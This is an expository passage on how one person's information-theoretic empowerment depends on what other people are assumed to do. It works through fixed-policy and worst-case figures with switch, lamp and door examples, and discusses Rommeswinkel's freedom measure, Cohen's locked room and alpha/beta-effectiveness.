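# What other people are assumed to do when one person's empowerment is computed

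## What does one person's empowerment measure, and where do other people come in?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of action can affect what happens to it later. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general stand-in for the specific things that living creatures strive for, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee or money for a person. More of any of these leaves more options open, and they wanted a single number to capture that. Researchers have since proposed empowerment as an objective for AI systems that assist people.

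The definition of empowerment describes a single agent acting in a world. Most people share their world with others who also act on it, so one person's computed empowerment depends on what those others are assumed to do.

### Bits, information and capacity

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the engineer Claude Shannon measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. A device with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such devices have 2^N joint positions and store N bits. The bits add even though the numbers of possibilities multiply, which is a large part of why it is tempting to add up people's empowerment as well.

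If some possibilities are likelier than others, there is less to learn from finding out which one came true. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X takes account of this:

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

Now suppose that Ann has a switch and a lamp, and the lamp is on exactly when the switch is up. Write A for the position of the switch and R for the state of the lamp. The mutual information between them is the uncertainty about the lamp that disappears once an onlooker knows the position of the switch:

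I(A;R) = H(R) − H(R|A)

This comes to 1 bit if Ann sets the switch by tossing a fair coin, and 0.47 bits if she puts it up nine times in ten. It comes to zero if she always puts the switch up, because the lamp is always on and the onlooker learns nothing from the switch.

The wiring is the same in all three cases. Mutual information depends both on how often Ann makes each choice and on what each choice leads to. The second ingredient, the table of probabilities p(r|a), is what information theorists call the channel. Channel capacity gets rid of the first ingredient by maximising over it:

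C = max over p(a) of I(A;R)

Ann's lamp has a capacity of 1 bit however she uses it. If faulty wiring put the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew how the switch was set. The capacity would then be 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, the most that any way of using the switch could convey. Shannon made the same distinction between capacity and use for a teletype with 32 symbols. The channel can carry 5 bits per symbol, but how much it does carry depends on the source that feeds it.

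### Empowerment as a capacity

Klyubin and colleagues treated acting as sending a message to oneself through the world. The agent performs a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and then reads its sensor, S. Its empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the one to the other:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n})

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, explains the idea more plainly. An agent has no control if its hundred different actions all have the same perceived result, but it has two futures to choose from if it can reliably bring about two distinguishable states. When every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. In the paper's example, an agent on an endless grid can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in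 two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

They then put a box on the grid that the agent can push. Empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits close to the box, because ending in the same cell with the box in two different places now counts as two outcomes. If the box's position is removed from the sensor, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere. Any empowerment figure therefore depends on what is chosen to count as an outcome.

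Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what an agent could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years, stress that the mixture of actions that achieves the capacity need not resemble anything the agent actually does, even if the agent is trying to become more empowered. If Ann likes a bright room and always puts her switch up, her behaviour generates zero bits, although she gets what she wants every time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, by Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), uses a simulation to estimate the typical gap between capacity and behaviour. They drew 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five possible outcomes, gave the person one of the outcomes at random as a goal, and let the person choose the best action for it. Capacity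 averaged 0.585 bits, and the person's behaviour generated 0.497. They call the difference the capacity margin, and they don't consider it a defect in the person's behaviour, because someone pursuing one of N goals never needs more than log₂ N bits of the channel.

### Power over goals

Capacity counts every difference in outcome, including differences nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built a case where this goes badly wrong. A robot can either unlock a board of seven toggles for a person while blocking every move towards the four goals the person might have, or freeze the toggles and let the goal moves work. Unlocking the toggles gives the person 9 bits of empowerment over three steps, but no goal is attainable. Freezing them gives only 3.70 bits, but the person can reach any of the four goals with certainty.

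The second family of measures, goal-based power, starts from a person's possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) lists these goals and uses the probability that the person would reach each one if they tried, discounted for delay. The measure raises each probability to a power, adds the results and takes the logarithm. If a person can reach any one of k goals with certainty and none of the others, the result is log₂ k bits. Someone who can make a room light or dark at will has 1 bit on either measure.

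The two families of measures can give different values when outcomes are uncertain. Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-based power is at least as large as empowerment in a one-off choice if every outcome is a goal, the person makes no mistakes and the probabilities are summed without being transformed. With her faulty switch, Ann can get light with probability 0.9 and dark with probability 0.9, so her goal-based power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, while the switch's capacity is 0.53 bits. The inequality can fail if the person makes mistakes. Mistakes lower goal-based power because it uses a model of how people actually behave when they want something, whereas capacity is computed from the most informative use of the switch, whether or not Ann would ever manage it.

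### A second person

The 2005 definition of empowerment groups everything except the agent's own sensor and actuator into one variable, the rest of the system, which includes other people. Klyubin and colleagues mention a predator, and suggest assuming that all the agent's actions have the same effect once it has been eaten, so that the agent's empowerment drops to zero. This assumption sets the agent's empowerment after it is eaten, but to work out which moves lead to being eaten, whoever computes empowerment must still decide how the predator hunts.

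The same gap opens when Ben joins Ann. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), describe two agents by a table p(r|a,b), the probability of each outcome given both actions. Ann's empowerment is the capacity of a table p(r|a), which has no b in it. What gets us from one to the other is Ben's policy, the rule that says what he does in each situation, possibly with some chance in it. In a one-off interaction his policy is just a probability q(b) for each of his actions, and Ann's channel is

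p(r|a) = Σ_b q(b) p(r|a,b)

Ann's empowerment can't be computed until someone specifies q, because without q there is no channel. Goal-based power also can't be computed without q, since her chance of reaching a goal depends on what Ben does.

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) states the usual single-agent view that empowerment depends only on the state, because it is a maximum over all the agent's policies. With two people, Ann's empowerment is a maximum over her own policies, but it still depends on Ben's policy. In the toggle board example, where the robot has Ben's role, the same person in the same state has 9 bits of empowerment under one robot policy and 3.70 bits under another.

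The formula also depends on what would happen if Ann set her switch one way or the other, which may not be clear from records of past behaviour. Suppose Ann and Ben have separate lamps and both turn them on at dusk. The position of her switch then perfectly predicts whether his lamp is on, but has no effect on it. Salge and colleagues therefore require the channel to describe the effects of interventions, with any common cause ruled out.

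### Two ways to wire two switches

Two small examples show most of what follows from the choice of q. In the first, the two-switch lamp, Ann and Ben each have a switch, and a single lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, as with many staircase lights. In the second, each switch has its own lamp. In both examples, the outcome r includes only the state of the lamp or lamps, not the positions of the switches.

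| Ann's switch | Ben's switch | Two-switch lamp | Separate lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | off | both off |
| down | up | on | only Ben's on |
| up | down | on | only Ann's on |
| up | up | off | both on |

Suppose Ben leaves his switch down. The shared lamp is then on exactly when Ann's switch is up, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If he leaves it up instead, the lamp is on exactly when her switch is down, and she still has 1 bit, because capacity doesn't depend on which position produces which state. By the same reasoning, Ben has 1 bit if Ann leaves her switch alone. Their empowerments add up to 2 bits, but the lamp has only two states, so it can carry at most 1 bit, whoever works the switches.

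If Ann and Ben have separate lamps, their individual figures are again 1 bit each. The sum of 2 bits is correct here, because two lamps have four joint states. The same individual figures therefore fit both a world with room for 2 bits and a world with room for only 1. Counting the goals each person can reach doesn't distinguish these worlds either, because with a shared lamp each person can get light or dark for certain while the other does nothing, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit each. The arithmetic is correct, but each person's figure assumes that the other does nothing.

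### What Ben might be doing

Sitting still is one of many policies, q, that other people could be assumed to follow. The literature has three main ways of choosing q, including those behind fixed-policy and worst-case figures. A fixed-policy figure is the power Ann has when everyone else's policy comes from habit, data or a convenient default and stays the same when she changes hers. A worst-case figure is the power she keeps when everyone else acts to reduce it as much as possible.

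The remaining option is to give Ben goals and assume he pursues them. His best response is the policy that serves those goals best, given what the others do. Ann may also be responding to him, so the calculation usually involves finding an equilibrium, which is a profile (one policy for each person) in which every policy is a best response to the rest. A best-response figure is Ann's power computed with the others acting this way, and it can change when their goals change.

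A single calculation may rely on more than one of these assumptions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups in which each agent seeks its own empowerment. The simulation first computes each agent's empowerment at an equilibrium, where each agent treats the others' actions as noise on its own channel. Then, when an agent picks its next move, the simulation holds all the other agents' actions at zero.

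Any such assumption must also specify who moves first and what each person sees. Writing Ben's policy as q(b) assumes that he acts without knowing what Ann has done. If he moves second and can see her switch, his policy becomes q(b|a), which can differ for each position of her switch, and he can do things that were impossible when he had to guess. What Ann sees matters too. If Ben has already moved, his switch is part of the state of the world, and Salge and colleagues report a general result that average empowerment is at least as high for an agent that knows that state as for one that does not. If Ann and Ben act at the same time, neither can know the other's action unless both use a common source of information, such as a signal they agreed on beforehand, as Capdepuy and colleagues point out.

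## What is measured when other people are held to a fixed policy?

A fixed-policy figure treats other people as part of the machinery. Ben's habits enter the calculation exactly as a loose wire would.

For the two-switch lamp the calculation is short. Suppose Ben raises his switch with probability q, and Ann can't see whether he has. If her switch is down, the lamp is on with probability q. If her switch is up, the lamp is off with probability q. In both cases an onlooker who knows only the position of Ann's switch is still uncertain about the lamp by

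H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits, the binary entropy of q. Ann can't change that by using her switch differently. She can only make the lamp's overall entropy as large as possible, and it reaches its ceiling of 1 bit when she puts her switch up half the time. Her empowerment is therefore

E = 1 − H(q)

| Chance that Ben raises his switch | Ann's empowerment (bits) | Her chance of getting the light or dark she wants | Her goal-based power (bits) |
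|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 90% | 0.848 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 75% | 0.585 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 90% | 0.848 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

In the last two columns, Ann is assumed to know q and set her switch accordingly, and the goal-based figure is the logarithm of the sum of her two chances. Ben's activity does not itself reduce her power. She has as much when he raises his switch on nine evenings in ten as when he raises it on one in ten. She loses power because she can't tell on which evenings he will raise it.

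If Ann sees Ben's switch before she sets her own, her empowerment is again 1 bit, even when he tosses a coin, because one of her two choices gives light and the other gives dark whatever position his switch is in. Capdepuy and colleagues write this quantity as I(A;R|B), the information that passes from Ann's action to the outcome once Ben's action is known. Capdepuy's earlier thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), separates two benefits of knowing the state of the world. An agent can better tell apart the effects of its actions, and it can choose its actions to suit the circumstances. Ann can have the first benefit without the second. If she sees Ben's switch only after she has set hers, she can work out from his switch and the lamp what her own choice did, so her empowerment is 1 bit if his switch counts among the things she senses.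 Yet her chance of getting light when she wants it is still one half.

### Unpredictable people and people who block

Empowerment is the largest achievable difference between two entropies, H(R) − H(R|A), and other people can reduce it by raising H(R|A) or lowering H(R). When Ben tosses a coin, H(R) stays at 1 bit and H(R|A) rises to 1 bit too, because the lamp still varies from evening to evening but Ann's switch explains none of the variation. Blocking lowers H(R) instead. If Ben takes the bulb out, the lamp stays dark and Ann has nothing to influence. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows both effects in a simulation of a taxi on a grid. Each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction, which makes results less predictable, and a taxi in a corner has low empowerment because it has few places to go.

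Suppose that Ben secretly removes the bulb on half of all evenings and otherwise leaves everything alone. The lamp is now lit only if Ann's switch is up, but it can be dark with her switch in either position. Her empowerment is log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits, which she would achieve by putting her switch up on two evenings in five. When Ben instead tosses a coin for his switch, her empowerment is zero, although he interferes on half the evenings in both cases.

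If Ann can look before she acts, her empowerment against the coin-tossing Ben rises from 0 to 1 bit. Against the Ben who removes bulbs, it rises only from 0.32 to an average of 0.5 bits, because she has 1 bit on evenings when she finds the bulb in place and none on the others. Looking makes up for all the empowerment she lost to Ben's unpredictability, but not for what she loses when the bulb is missing. A single empowerment figure doesn't show which problem Ann has, so anyone who wants to help her needs the two entropies separately.

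### Choosing the policy to hold fixed

Four ways of choosing q are common or natural, and each answers a different question.

| Ben's policy | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| He does nothing | What could Ann do if nobody else acted? | A definition of doing nothing |
| He takes each of his actions equally often | How much influence does Ann keep among people whose behaviour is a complete mystery? | A list of his possible actions |
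| He does what he usually does | How much do Ann's choices matter among people who behave as they do now? | Records of his behaviour in each situation |
| He pursues each goal he might have, and the analyst averages the resulting behaviour | How much do Ann's choices matter beside someone who has purposes that she doesn't know? | A list of possible goals, how likely each is, and a model of how he pursues them |

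Assuming that other people do nothing requires no data about their behaviour, but it does require a natural definition of doing nothing. Mechanical systems have one: in the paired pendulums that Shah and colleagues simulate, joined by a tendon, a pendulum without control simply swings. They hold other agents' actions at zero when an agent picks its move. In their other system, a flock, zero action already includes some behaviour, because uncontrolled members usually converge on a shared heading. For people, what counts as doing nothing is often a matter of opinion. A caretaker who does nothing may leave the door locked or open, depending on how he left it the night before, and Ann's computed empowerment depends on whether it is locked.

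If an analyst assumes that other people act uniformly at random, which seems neutral when nothing is known about them, the result depends on how the analyst lists their actions. Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds for testing AI assistants, uses an assumption of this kind for movement. Suppose the list gives Ben two actions, raising his switch or leaving it. Then q = 0.5 and Ann has 0 bits. If the list also includes leaving the switch and drawing the curtains as a separate action, q = 1/3 and Ann has 0.08 bits, although nothing about the lamp has changed.

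When an analyst averages over other people's goals, the result can depend on whether the averaging comes before or after empowerment is computed. Suppose that Ben is equally likely to want light or dark, and that he expects Ann's switch to stay down. He raises his own switch if he wants light and leaves it alone if he wants dark. Averaging his behaviour first gives q = 0.5 and 0 bits for Ann. If the analyst instead computes Ann's empowerment separately for each of Ben's goals, it is 1 bit both times, so the average is 1 bit. The lower figure is right if Ann has no idea what Ben wants, and the higher one if she knows. Heitzig and Potham's design for an AI system averages over other people's goals, so the order also affects what the system does.

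Using Ben's observed habit can give a badly wrong figure if he would react to a change in what Ann does, even though it looks like the most scientific option because it replaces a convention with evidence. Suppose he likes a lit room and would flick his switch within a second of the lamp going dark. For a year Ann has put her switch up every evening, and Ben has never touched his. Accurate records of that year give q = 0, which makes Ann's figure 1 bit. In fact she can't keep the room dark for longer than a second, and she has no power over how the evening turns out.

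The other assumptions also fail here. Assuming that Ben does nothing gives Ann 1 bit too. Assuming that he acts at random gives the right number, 0 bits, but it treats him as unpredictable and so wrongly implies that seeing his switch would help her. Averaging over his possible goals misses the problem as long as the model has him plan around Ann's usual behaviour. For example, if the analyst is sure that he wants light, the model has him leave his switch alone, and Ann again gets 1 bit.

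A fixed-policy figure can also be too low because it leaves out how other people would react. If Ben flips his switch at random because he doesn't care about the lamp, Ann's empowerment computed from the records is 0 bits. But if he would stop when she asked him to, she could raise it to 1 bit by asking.

A fixed policy can produce different actions in different states, and some of these errors come from confusing it with a fixed action. "Raise the switch whenever the lamp goes dark" is a fixed policy, and an analyst who knew it would correctly give Ann 0 bits for the evening's final outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold a robot's policy fixed in this sense. The robot's policy takes in the current state of the world, so the robot can respond to what the person did at the previous step, and the person's computed empowerment reflects that response.

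For a robot this is often reasonable, because someone wrote or trained the rule and can inspect or test it. For Ben, the analyst needs evenings on which Ann leaves her switch down, and the records contain none. An experiment could supply them. But even the complete rule will give misleading results if Ben changes it once he notices that Ann has changed hers, for instance by taping her switch in place after a week of dark evenings. Goal-based figures have the same limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues vary the person's goal from one term of the sum to the next but keep the robot's policy the same whatever the goal. Their figure therefore leaves out the help a robot could give by learning what the person wanted and adopting a new rule for it.

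### Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom

Economists developed a closely related measure while studying freedom. They had long measured a person's freedom by the set of options open to them, for example by counting the options. Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1994 that this fails when people interact, because one person's choice changes what another can have, so nobody has a well-defined set of options. Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, avoids this problem by adding information about how people actually play.

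The setting is a policy maker who chooses between institutions without knowing anyone's utility. A "process" consists of the rules of an interaction together with the probabilities that people in each role use each strategy, where a strategy is a full plan for every situation that might arise. Rommeswinkel requires the policy maker's ranking of processes to satisfy six axioms:

- Rationality: the policy maker can compare any two processes, and the comparisons are consistent with one another.
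- Continuity: similar information about behaviour leads to similar rankings.
- Outcome Equivalence: two processes rank equally if people's strategies, with the frequencies at which they use them, lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- Lottery Independence: where nobody has any influence and chance decides everything, the policy maker follows the standard rule for ranking lotteries by expected value.
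- Strategy Independence: if the policy maker learns that nature made a choice that had seemed to be a person's own, the resulting change in value doesn't depend on the other choices people make. Finding out that genes determine who dislikes bitter vegetables should count the same whether or not genes also determine who smokes.
- Subprocess Monotonicity: improving one part of an interaction improves the whole, provided that this part leads to outcomes that the rest doesn't.

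The proviso in the last axiom protects real choices, such as whether to sit or stand on a bus. Without it, a policy maker who is indifferent between forcing people to sit and forcing them to stand could replace the "sit" branch with a second "stand" branch and count the result as equally good, even though the person could then only stand.

If each person has at least four pairs of outcomes that matter to the policy maker, the axioms hold exactly when the value of a process is a sum over people of

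U_i = (expected value of i's outcome) + d_i × I(i's strategy; i's outcome)

The first term uses the policy maker's own values. The second term is mutual information, which Rommeswinkel interprets as the person's freedom. The weight d_i can be any number, including zero, so someone can accept the axioms' measure of freedom without valuing freedom.

Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom is the quantity that empowerment maximises, but it is computed from Ann's actual behaviour as well as Ben's. If Ben raises his switch one time in ten and Ann chooses up on nine evenings in ten, her empowerment is 0.53 bits but her freedom is 0.21. If she always chooses up, her freedom is zero, because under Outcome Equivalence an option that nobody ever takes adds nothing. Rommeswinkel defends this by arguing that an analyst can never list every possible action, such as a bus passenger building her own vehicle,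 and that the measure concerns roles in an institution and the many people who fill them. But if hardly anyone in a role ever takes a certain option, the reason may be its cost or that hardly anyone wants it, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

Observed frequencies can also mislead because a fixed strategy and a varying one can produce the same frequencies. If Ann's fixed rule is to toss a coin every evening, that rule is her strategy, and her freedom is zero because her strategy never varies. If she makes a new decision each evening, with the same frequencies, her freedom can be as high as 1 bit. Rommeswinkel concedes that records of actions don't distinguish these cases and that experiments would be needed to tell them apart.

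The main application is to the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A passenger decides whether to walk or wait for the bus, and the driver decides whether to stop. Once aboard, she is told to give up her seat to a white passenger. She can yield and stand, or refuse. If she refuses, the driver either respects her legal right to the seat or calls the police. An analyst can't measure her freedom from the rules alone. Including only lawful actions would leave out things drivers actually did, while counting every possible action would credit her with an option to refuse that very few women dared to take.

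For the part of the journey after boarding, Rommeswinkel's formula uses three proportions: the share of passengers who are black, the share of black passengers who refuse to give up their seats and go to jail, and the share of white passengers who give up their seats voluntarily. In a made-up case where half the passengers are black and all of them yield, while half the white passengers yield and the rest stay seated, the formula gives 0.31 bits for the role of passenger. Taken separately, white passengers have 1 bit and black passengers have none, which averages to 0.5. The figure for the role is lower because part of what happens to a passenger depends on race, which she didn't choose. The arithmetic is the same as for the lamp with the missing bulb, with Ann choosing up half the time and race in place of Ben.

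If one black passenger in a hundred refuses and goes to jail for it, the figure rises to 0.35 bits. Rommeswinkel notes that the measure increases with the share of such refusals as long as they are rare, and that it does not depend on how good or bad an outcome is. Jail counts as one more outcome that a passenger's choice can bring about, and only the policy maker's valuation of outcomes can account for how bad it is.

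The Montgomery case also shows the limits of holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Given how drivers and police usually acted, a black passenger who refused to give up a seat could expect only to be arrested. Yet Rosa Parks's refusal in December 1955 led to a boycott and eventually to new rules on seating. Thousands of people changed their behaviour in response, which a fixed policy based on people's usual behaviour in 1955 would not have included.

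Markets come closer to satisfying the assumption, because a single shopper has almost no effect on prices, so the others have almost nothing to react to. Rommeswinkel's other application is such an economy, where people's tastes determine their strategies and shocks to productivity and product quality act as noise. The best tax depends on which outcomes are counted. A flat tax maximises people's control over how much they consume. A progressive tax can give them more control over how much they work if productivity varies mainly from person to person, because it evens out differences they didn't choose.

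### Cohen's locked room

Andreas Schmidt's *Does collective unfreedom matter?* quotes a 1983 case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen in which fixed-policy reasoning seems correct for each person and wrong for the group. Ten people are in a room with one locked door and a single heavy key. Anyone can use the key to leave, but the door opens just wide enough for one person and then shuts for good. Nobody tries to leave, so each of the ten is free to go without anyone standing in the way. But they are not free to go together, and Cohen calls this collective unfreedom.

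Cohen (1985), in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, claims that workers can be unfree as a class even when each of them is free to leave it. He was responding to defenders of capitalism, who had said that nothing forces workers to remain workers because any of them could save up and start a business. Cohen accepts that each worker is free to leave, on the ground that there are more ways out than workers trying to use them.

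That reason is a statement about q. It holds fixed the number of people who are actually trying to leave while we ask what one more person could do. In the room nobody is trying to leave, so any one of the ten can leave or stay and has 1 bit of power. We calculate all ten figures from the same observed behaviour, but for each one we suppose that a different person leaves, which would make it impossible for the other nine to leave. That is why ten people can each have 1 bit even though the room has only eleven possible outcomes.

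The figure changes quickly if the others stop sitting still. Suppose that each of the other nine goes for the key with probability p, and that everyone who goes for it has an equal chance of getting it. Ann's chance of leaving, if she tries, is

(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰) / 10p

At p = 0 Ann is certain to get out. At p = 0.1 her chance is 65%, and at p = 1, when everyone tries, it is 10%. Her goal-based power over leaving and staying falls from 1 bit to 0.72 and then 0.14 bits. Even the certainty at p = 0 depends on the others staying in their seats when they see Ann walk towards the key. That they have sat quietly so far is poor evidence that they would.

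John Gray, who holds that capitalist institutions promote freedom best, replied with the example of a telephone network in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (1988). The network can't carry everyone's calls at once, so each subscriber can make a call only if most of the others aren't making one. Yet nobody concludes that telephone users are unfree as a class. If Cohen's reasoning proved that workers are unfree, it would prove the same of people who share almost any facility.

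Cohen can accept the comparison and deny that it weakens his argument. According to Gray's notes, Cohen approved of Jon Elster's remark that structures of collective unfreedom "pervade social life". A collective unfreedom can be real but trivial, and the telephone is a trivial case because Ann's ability to call hardly depends on what any other subscriber does. Suppose ten subscribers share five lines and each of the other nine is on the phone a tenth of the time. Ann finds a free line on 99.9% of her attempts, compared with her 65% chance of leaving the room when the others are equally active. If the lines are busy, she can also try again in ten minutes, whereas the door never reopens. How much Cohen's point matters for workers therefore depends on how many ways out there are and how many people would use them, and we can't learn either number from the thought experiment.

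Schmidt adds a reason to worry about the room even if nobody in it ever moves. On the liberal view of freedom, a person is unfree only if other people actually stop them, or would if they tried to act. On the republican view, which Schmidt favours here, a person is unfree if others merely have unchecked power to interfere. Any one of the ten can lock in the other nine for life, and Ann can remove that threat only by leaving and locking the others in herself. Telephone subscribers have no comparable power over one another, because blocking a single call would take many of them acting together.

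Another philosopher, Matthew Kramer, tries to explain the room without this step. He argues that the freedom to leave without trapping anyone is worth more than the freedom to leave by trapping nine people, so each prisoner has less valuable freedom than in a room with an ordinary door. Schmidt answers with a variation in which nine of the ten prisoners are convicts and the tenth is innocent. If someone else left first, each convict would serve exactly the sentence they deserve, but the innocent prisoner would be locked up for life. The innocent prisoner has to wait two hours before leaving. Nobody else moves during that time, and afterwards the innocent prisoner can leave without wronging anyone, so Kramer's explanation no longer applies. Yet during those two hours, any of the convicts could have permanently ended the innocent prisoner's freedom by leaving. A fixed-policy figure shows no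 loss, because it is based on what the convicts did, and they stayed where they were. To detect the danger, the analyst has to ask what would have happened if one of them had got up.

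## How much power is left if other people do their worst?

A worst-case figure measures what Ann can still bring about when everyone else acts to stop her. Computing it doesn't require data on how other people behave. The analyst only has to list their possible actions and decide what they know when they act. With the two-switch lamp, the result depends almost entirely on what Ben knows when he acts. Ann can choose light or dark if Ben sets his switch first and she can see it, but Ben can choose if he sets his after seeing hers.

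### Alpha- and beta-effectiveness

Game theorists have two definitions of what a person or group can bring about, and they differ in who has to commit first. Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, formulated both, and Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, worked out some of their consequences. If people choose definite actions, without randomising, the definitions are:

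- Ann is alpha-effective for a set of outcomes if one of her actions leads to an outcome in that set whatever the others do.
- Ann is beta-effective for a set of outcomes if, for anything the others might do, some action of hers leads to an outcome in that set.

Alpha-effectiveness is the stronger condition because the same action has to work whatever the others do. A beta-effective person may need a different action in each case, and so may need to know what the others are doing.

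With the two-switch lamp, Ann is not alpha-effective for light, because Ben can keep the lamp off by setting his switch to the same position as hers. She is not alpha-effective for dark either, since he can keep the lamp on by setting his switch to the opposite position. But she is beta-effective for both, because wherever Ben's switch is, one position of hers gives light and the other gives dark.

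Ben is in the same position. Ann is beta-effective for light while he is beta-effective for dark, and they can't both get their way. Alpha-effectiveness never leads to such a conflict, because everyone could use their guarantees at the same time. If Ann and Ben have separate lamps, each is alpha-effective for turning their own lamp on and for turning it off. Assuming the worst case therefore distinguishes the two wirings, although Ann and Ben each had 1 bit under both when the other did nothing.

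Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, has an example with the same structure as the lamp. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each has the right to choose which to wear. If they dress at the same time, each can guarantee the colour of their own shirt, but neither can guarantee that the shirts match. If the second person dresses after seeing the first, she can guarantee a match. Dressing second gives her a power that the right to choose a shirt doesn't include, even though nobody's rights have changed.

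Randomising removes the difference between alpha and beta if there are two people and each cares only about an average score. Suppose Ann scores 1 for light and 0 for dark. She can guarantee an average of one half by tossing a coin to set her switch, and Ben can stop her averaging more by tossing a coin to set his. Aumann notes that alpha and beta coincide in every two-person game of this kind, by a theorem of John von Neumann's, but can differ when there are three players.

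In Aumann's example, two partners jointly pick one of two options, and a third person picks one too. If both sides pick the first option, one partner gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both pick the second, the gain and loss are swapped, and if the sides pick differently, neither partner gains or loses. If the partners know that the third person picks the first option 70% of the time, they can pick it 30% of the time and both break even on average. The gap remains because the partners have two scores to protect with one choice, and no single mix of the two options protects both scores against everything the third person might do.

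### The worst case in bits

For empowerment, the worst case is the lowest capacity that any policy of Ben's would leave Ann:

W = min over q(b) of max over p(a) of I(A;R)

This quantity is the minimax capacity. As written, it has the order of beta-effectiveness, in which Ben settles on a policy and Ann picks her mixture of actions knowing it. In the order of alpha-effectiveness, Ann would commit to a mixture first and Ben would then choose the policy that leaves her the least power. Both orders give the same number as long as Ben can't see which action Ann takes.

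Two properties of mutual information explain why. It is concave in Ann's policy, so if she mixes two ways of using her switch, she conveys at least the average of what each would convey. It is also convex in the channel, so if Ben mixes two policies, she conveys at most the average of what she would convey against each. This is because the onlooker would learn exactly that average if told which of Ben's two policies was in force, and can't learn more without being told. Given these two properties, extensions of von Neumann's theorem guarantee a saddle point, a pair of policies such that Ann can't raise the mutual information by changing only her policy and Ben can't lower it by changing only his.

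Radio engineers face the same problem when someone jams a signal. In 1960 the mathematicians David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian analysed what is now called the arbitrarily varying channel, a link that an opponent can alter from one symbol to the next. The saddle-point value is the rate at which messages get through whatever the jammer does, if the sender and receiver share a random code that the jammer doesn't know.

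In the two-switch lamp example, Ann's worst-case capacity is 0 bits, which occurs when Ben tosses a coin to set his switch. If he can't see her switch, he has to be unpredictable to reduce her capacity to 0, because any fixed action would leave her some control over the lamp.

If Ben can see Ann's switch and wants her in the dark, he no longer needs the coin, because he can keep the lamp off whatever she does. Ann has 0 bits in both cases, but with the coin she gets light on half the evenings when she wants it, and with Ben watching her switch she never gets it.

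A guarantee in bits also doesn't rule out bad luck. The minimum is taken over Ben's policies, but the information under each policy is an average over what happens, so someone guaranteed a bit or two may still fail completely on a particular evening.

### Three doors

The lamp is a harsh example because Ben's switch is exactly as powerful as Ann's. In a milder one, Ann stands in a hall with three doors. She picks one door and Ben bars one. If he has barred the one she picked, she stays in the hall. The four possible outcomes are that she ends up in the hall or beyond one of the three doors.

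Suppose first that Ben always bars the third door and Ann knows it. She can go through the first door or the second, or she can pick the third and stay in the hall. That gives her three distinguishable results and a capacity of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, the same as if Ben barred nothing, because staying in the hall counts as an outcome like any other.

If Ben chooses a door at random each time, without Ann seeing which, she gets through two times in three. Anyone who sees where she ends up then knows which door she picked. She stays in the hall the rest of the time, which could have happened with any of the doors. She therefore conveys two-thirds of 1.585 bits, or 1.057 bits.

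Random barring is also the worst that Ben can do without seeing her choice. If Ann picks each door equally often and Ben bars the doors with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the information works out as

I = log₂ 3 − H(q)/3

The entropy of Ben's choice can't exceed log₂ 3, so Ann always keeps at least 1.057 bits if she picks evenly. If Ben bars evenly, she can't keep more than that, so the two even mixtures are a saddle point.

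If Ben waits to see which door she picks and then bars it, she always stays in the hall and has 0 bits. Any power she keeps in the worst case therefore depends on his not knowing which door she will try. If he sees her choice half the time and bars that door, but guesses the rest of the time, she has 0.53 bits.

| What Ben does | Ann's empowerment (bits) | Her chance of reaching a room she wants | Her goal-based power over the four places (bits) |
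|---|---|---|---|
| Bars one door that she knows about | 1.585 | 100% for two rooms, 0% for the third | 1.585 |
| Bars a random door that she can't see | 1.057 | 67% | 1.222 |
| Bars her door after seeing her choice | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The goal-based figures count staying in the hall as one of four possible goals, and they assume that Ben doesn't know which goal Ann has. If he knows that she wants the second room, he can keep her out by barring the second door, even without seeing her choose anything. With the lamp, knowing that Ann wants light wouldn't help him unless he could also see her switch. Anyone who gives a worst-case figure for goals therefore needs to state what the opponent knows about the person's aims, as well as what he sees of her actions.

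Ann is beta-effective for getting out of the hall because Ben can bar only one door, but she isn't alpha-effective because he could bar whichever door she settles on. If she can choose at random and Ben can't see her choice, she can guarantee herself a two-thirds chance of getting out.

### Several opponents

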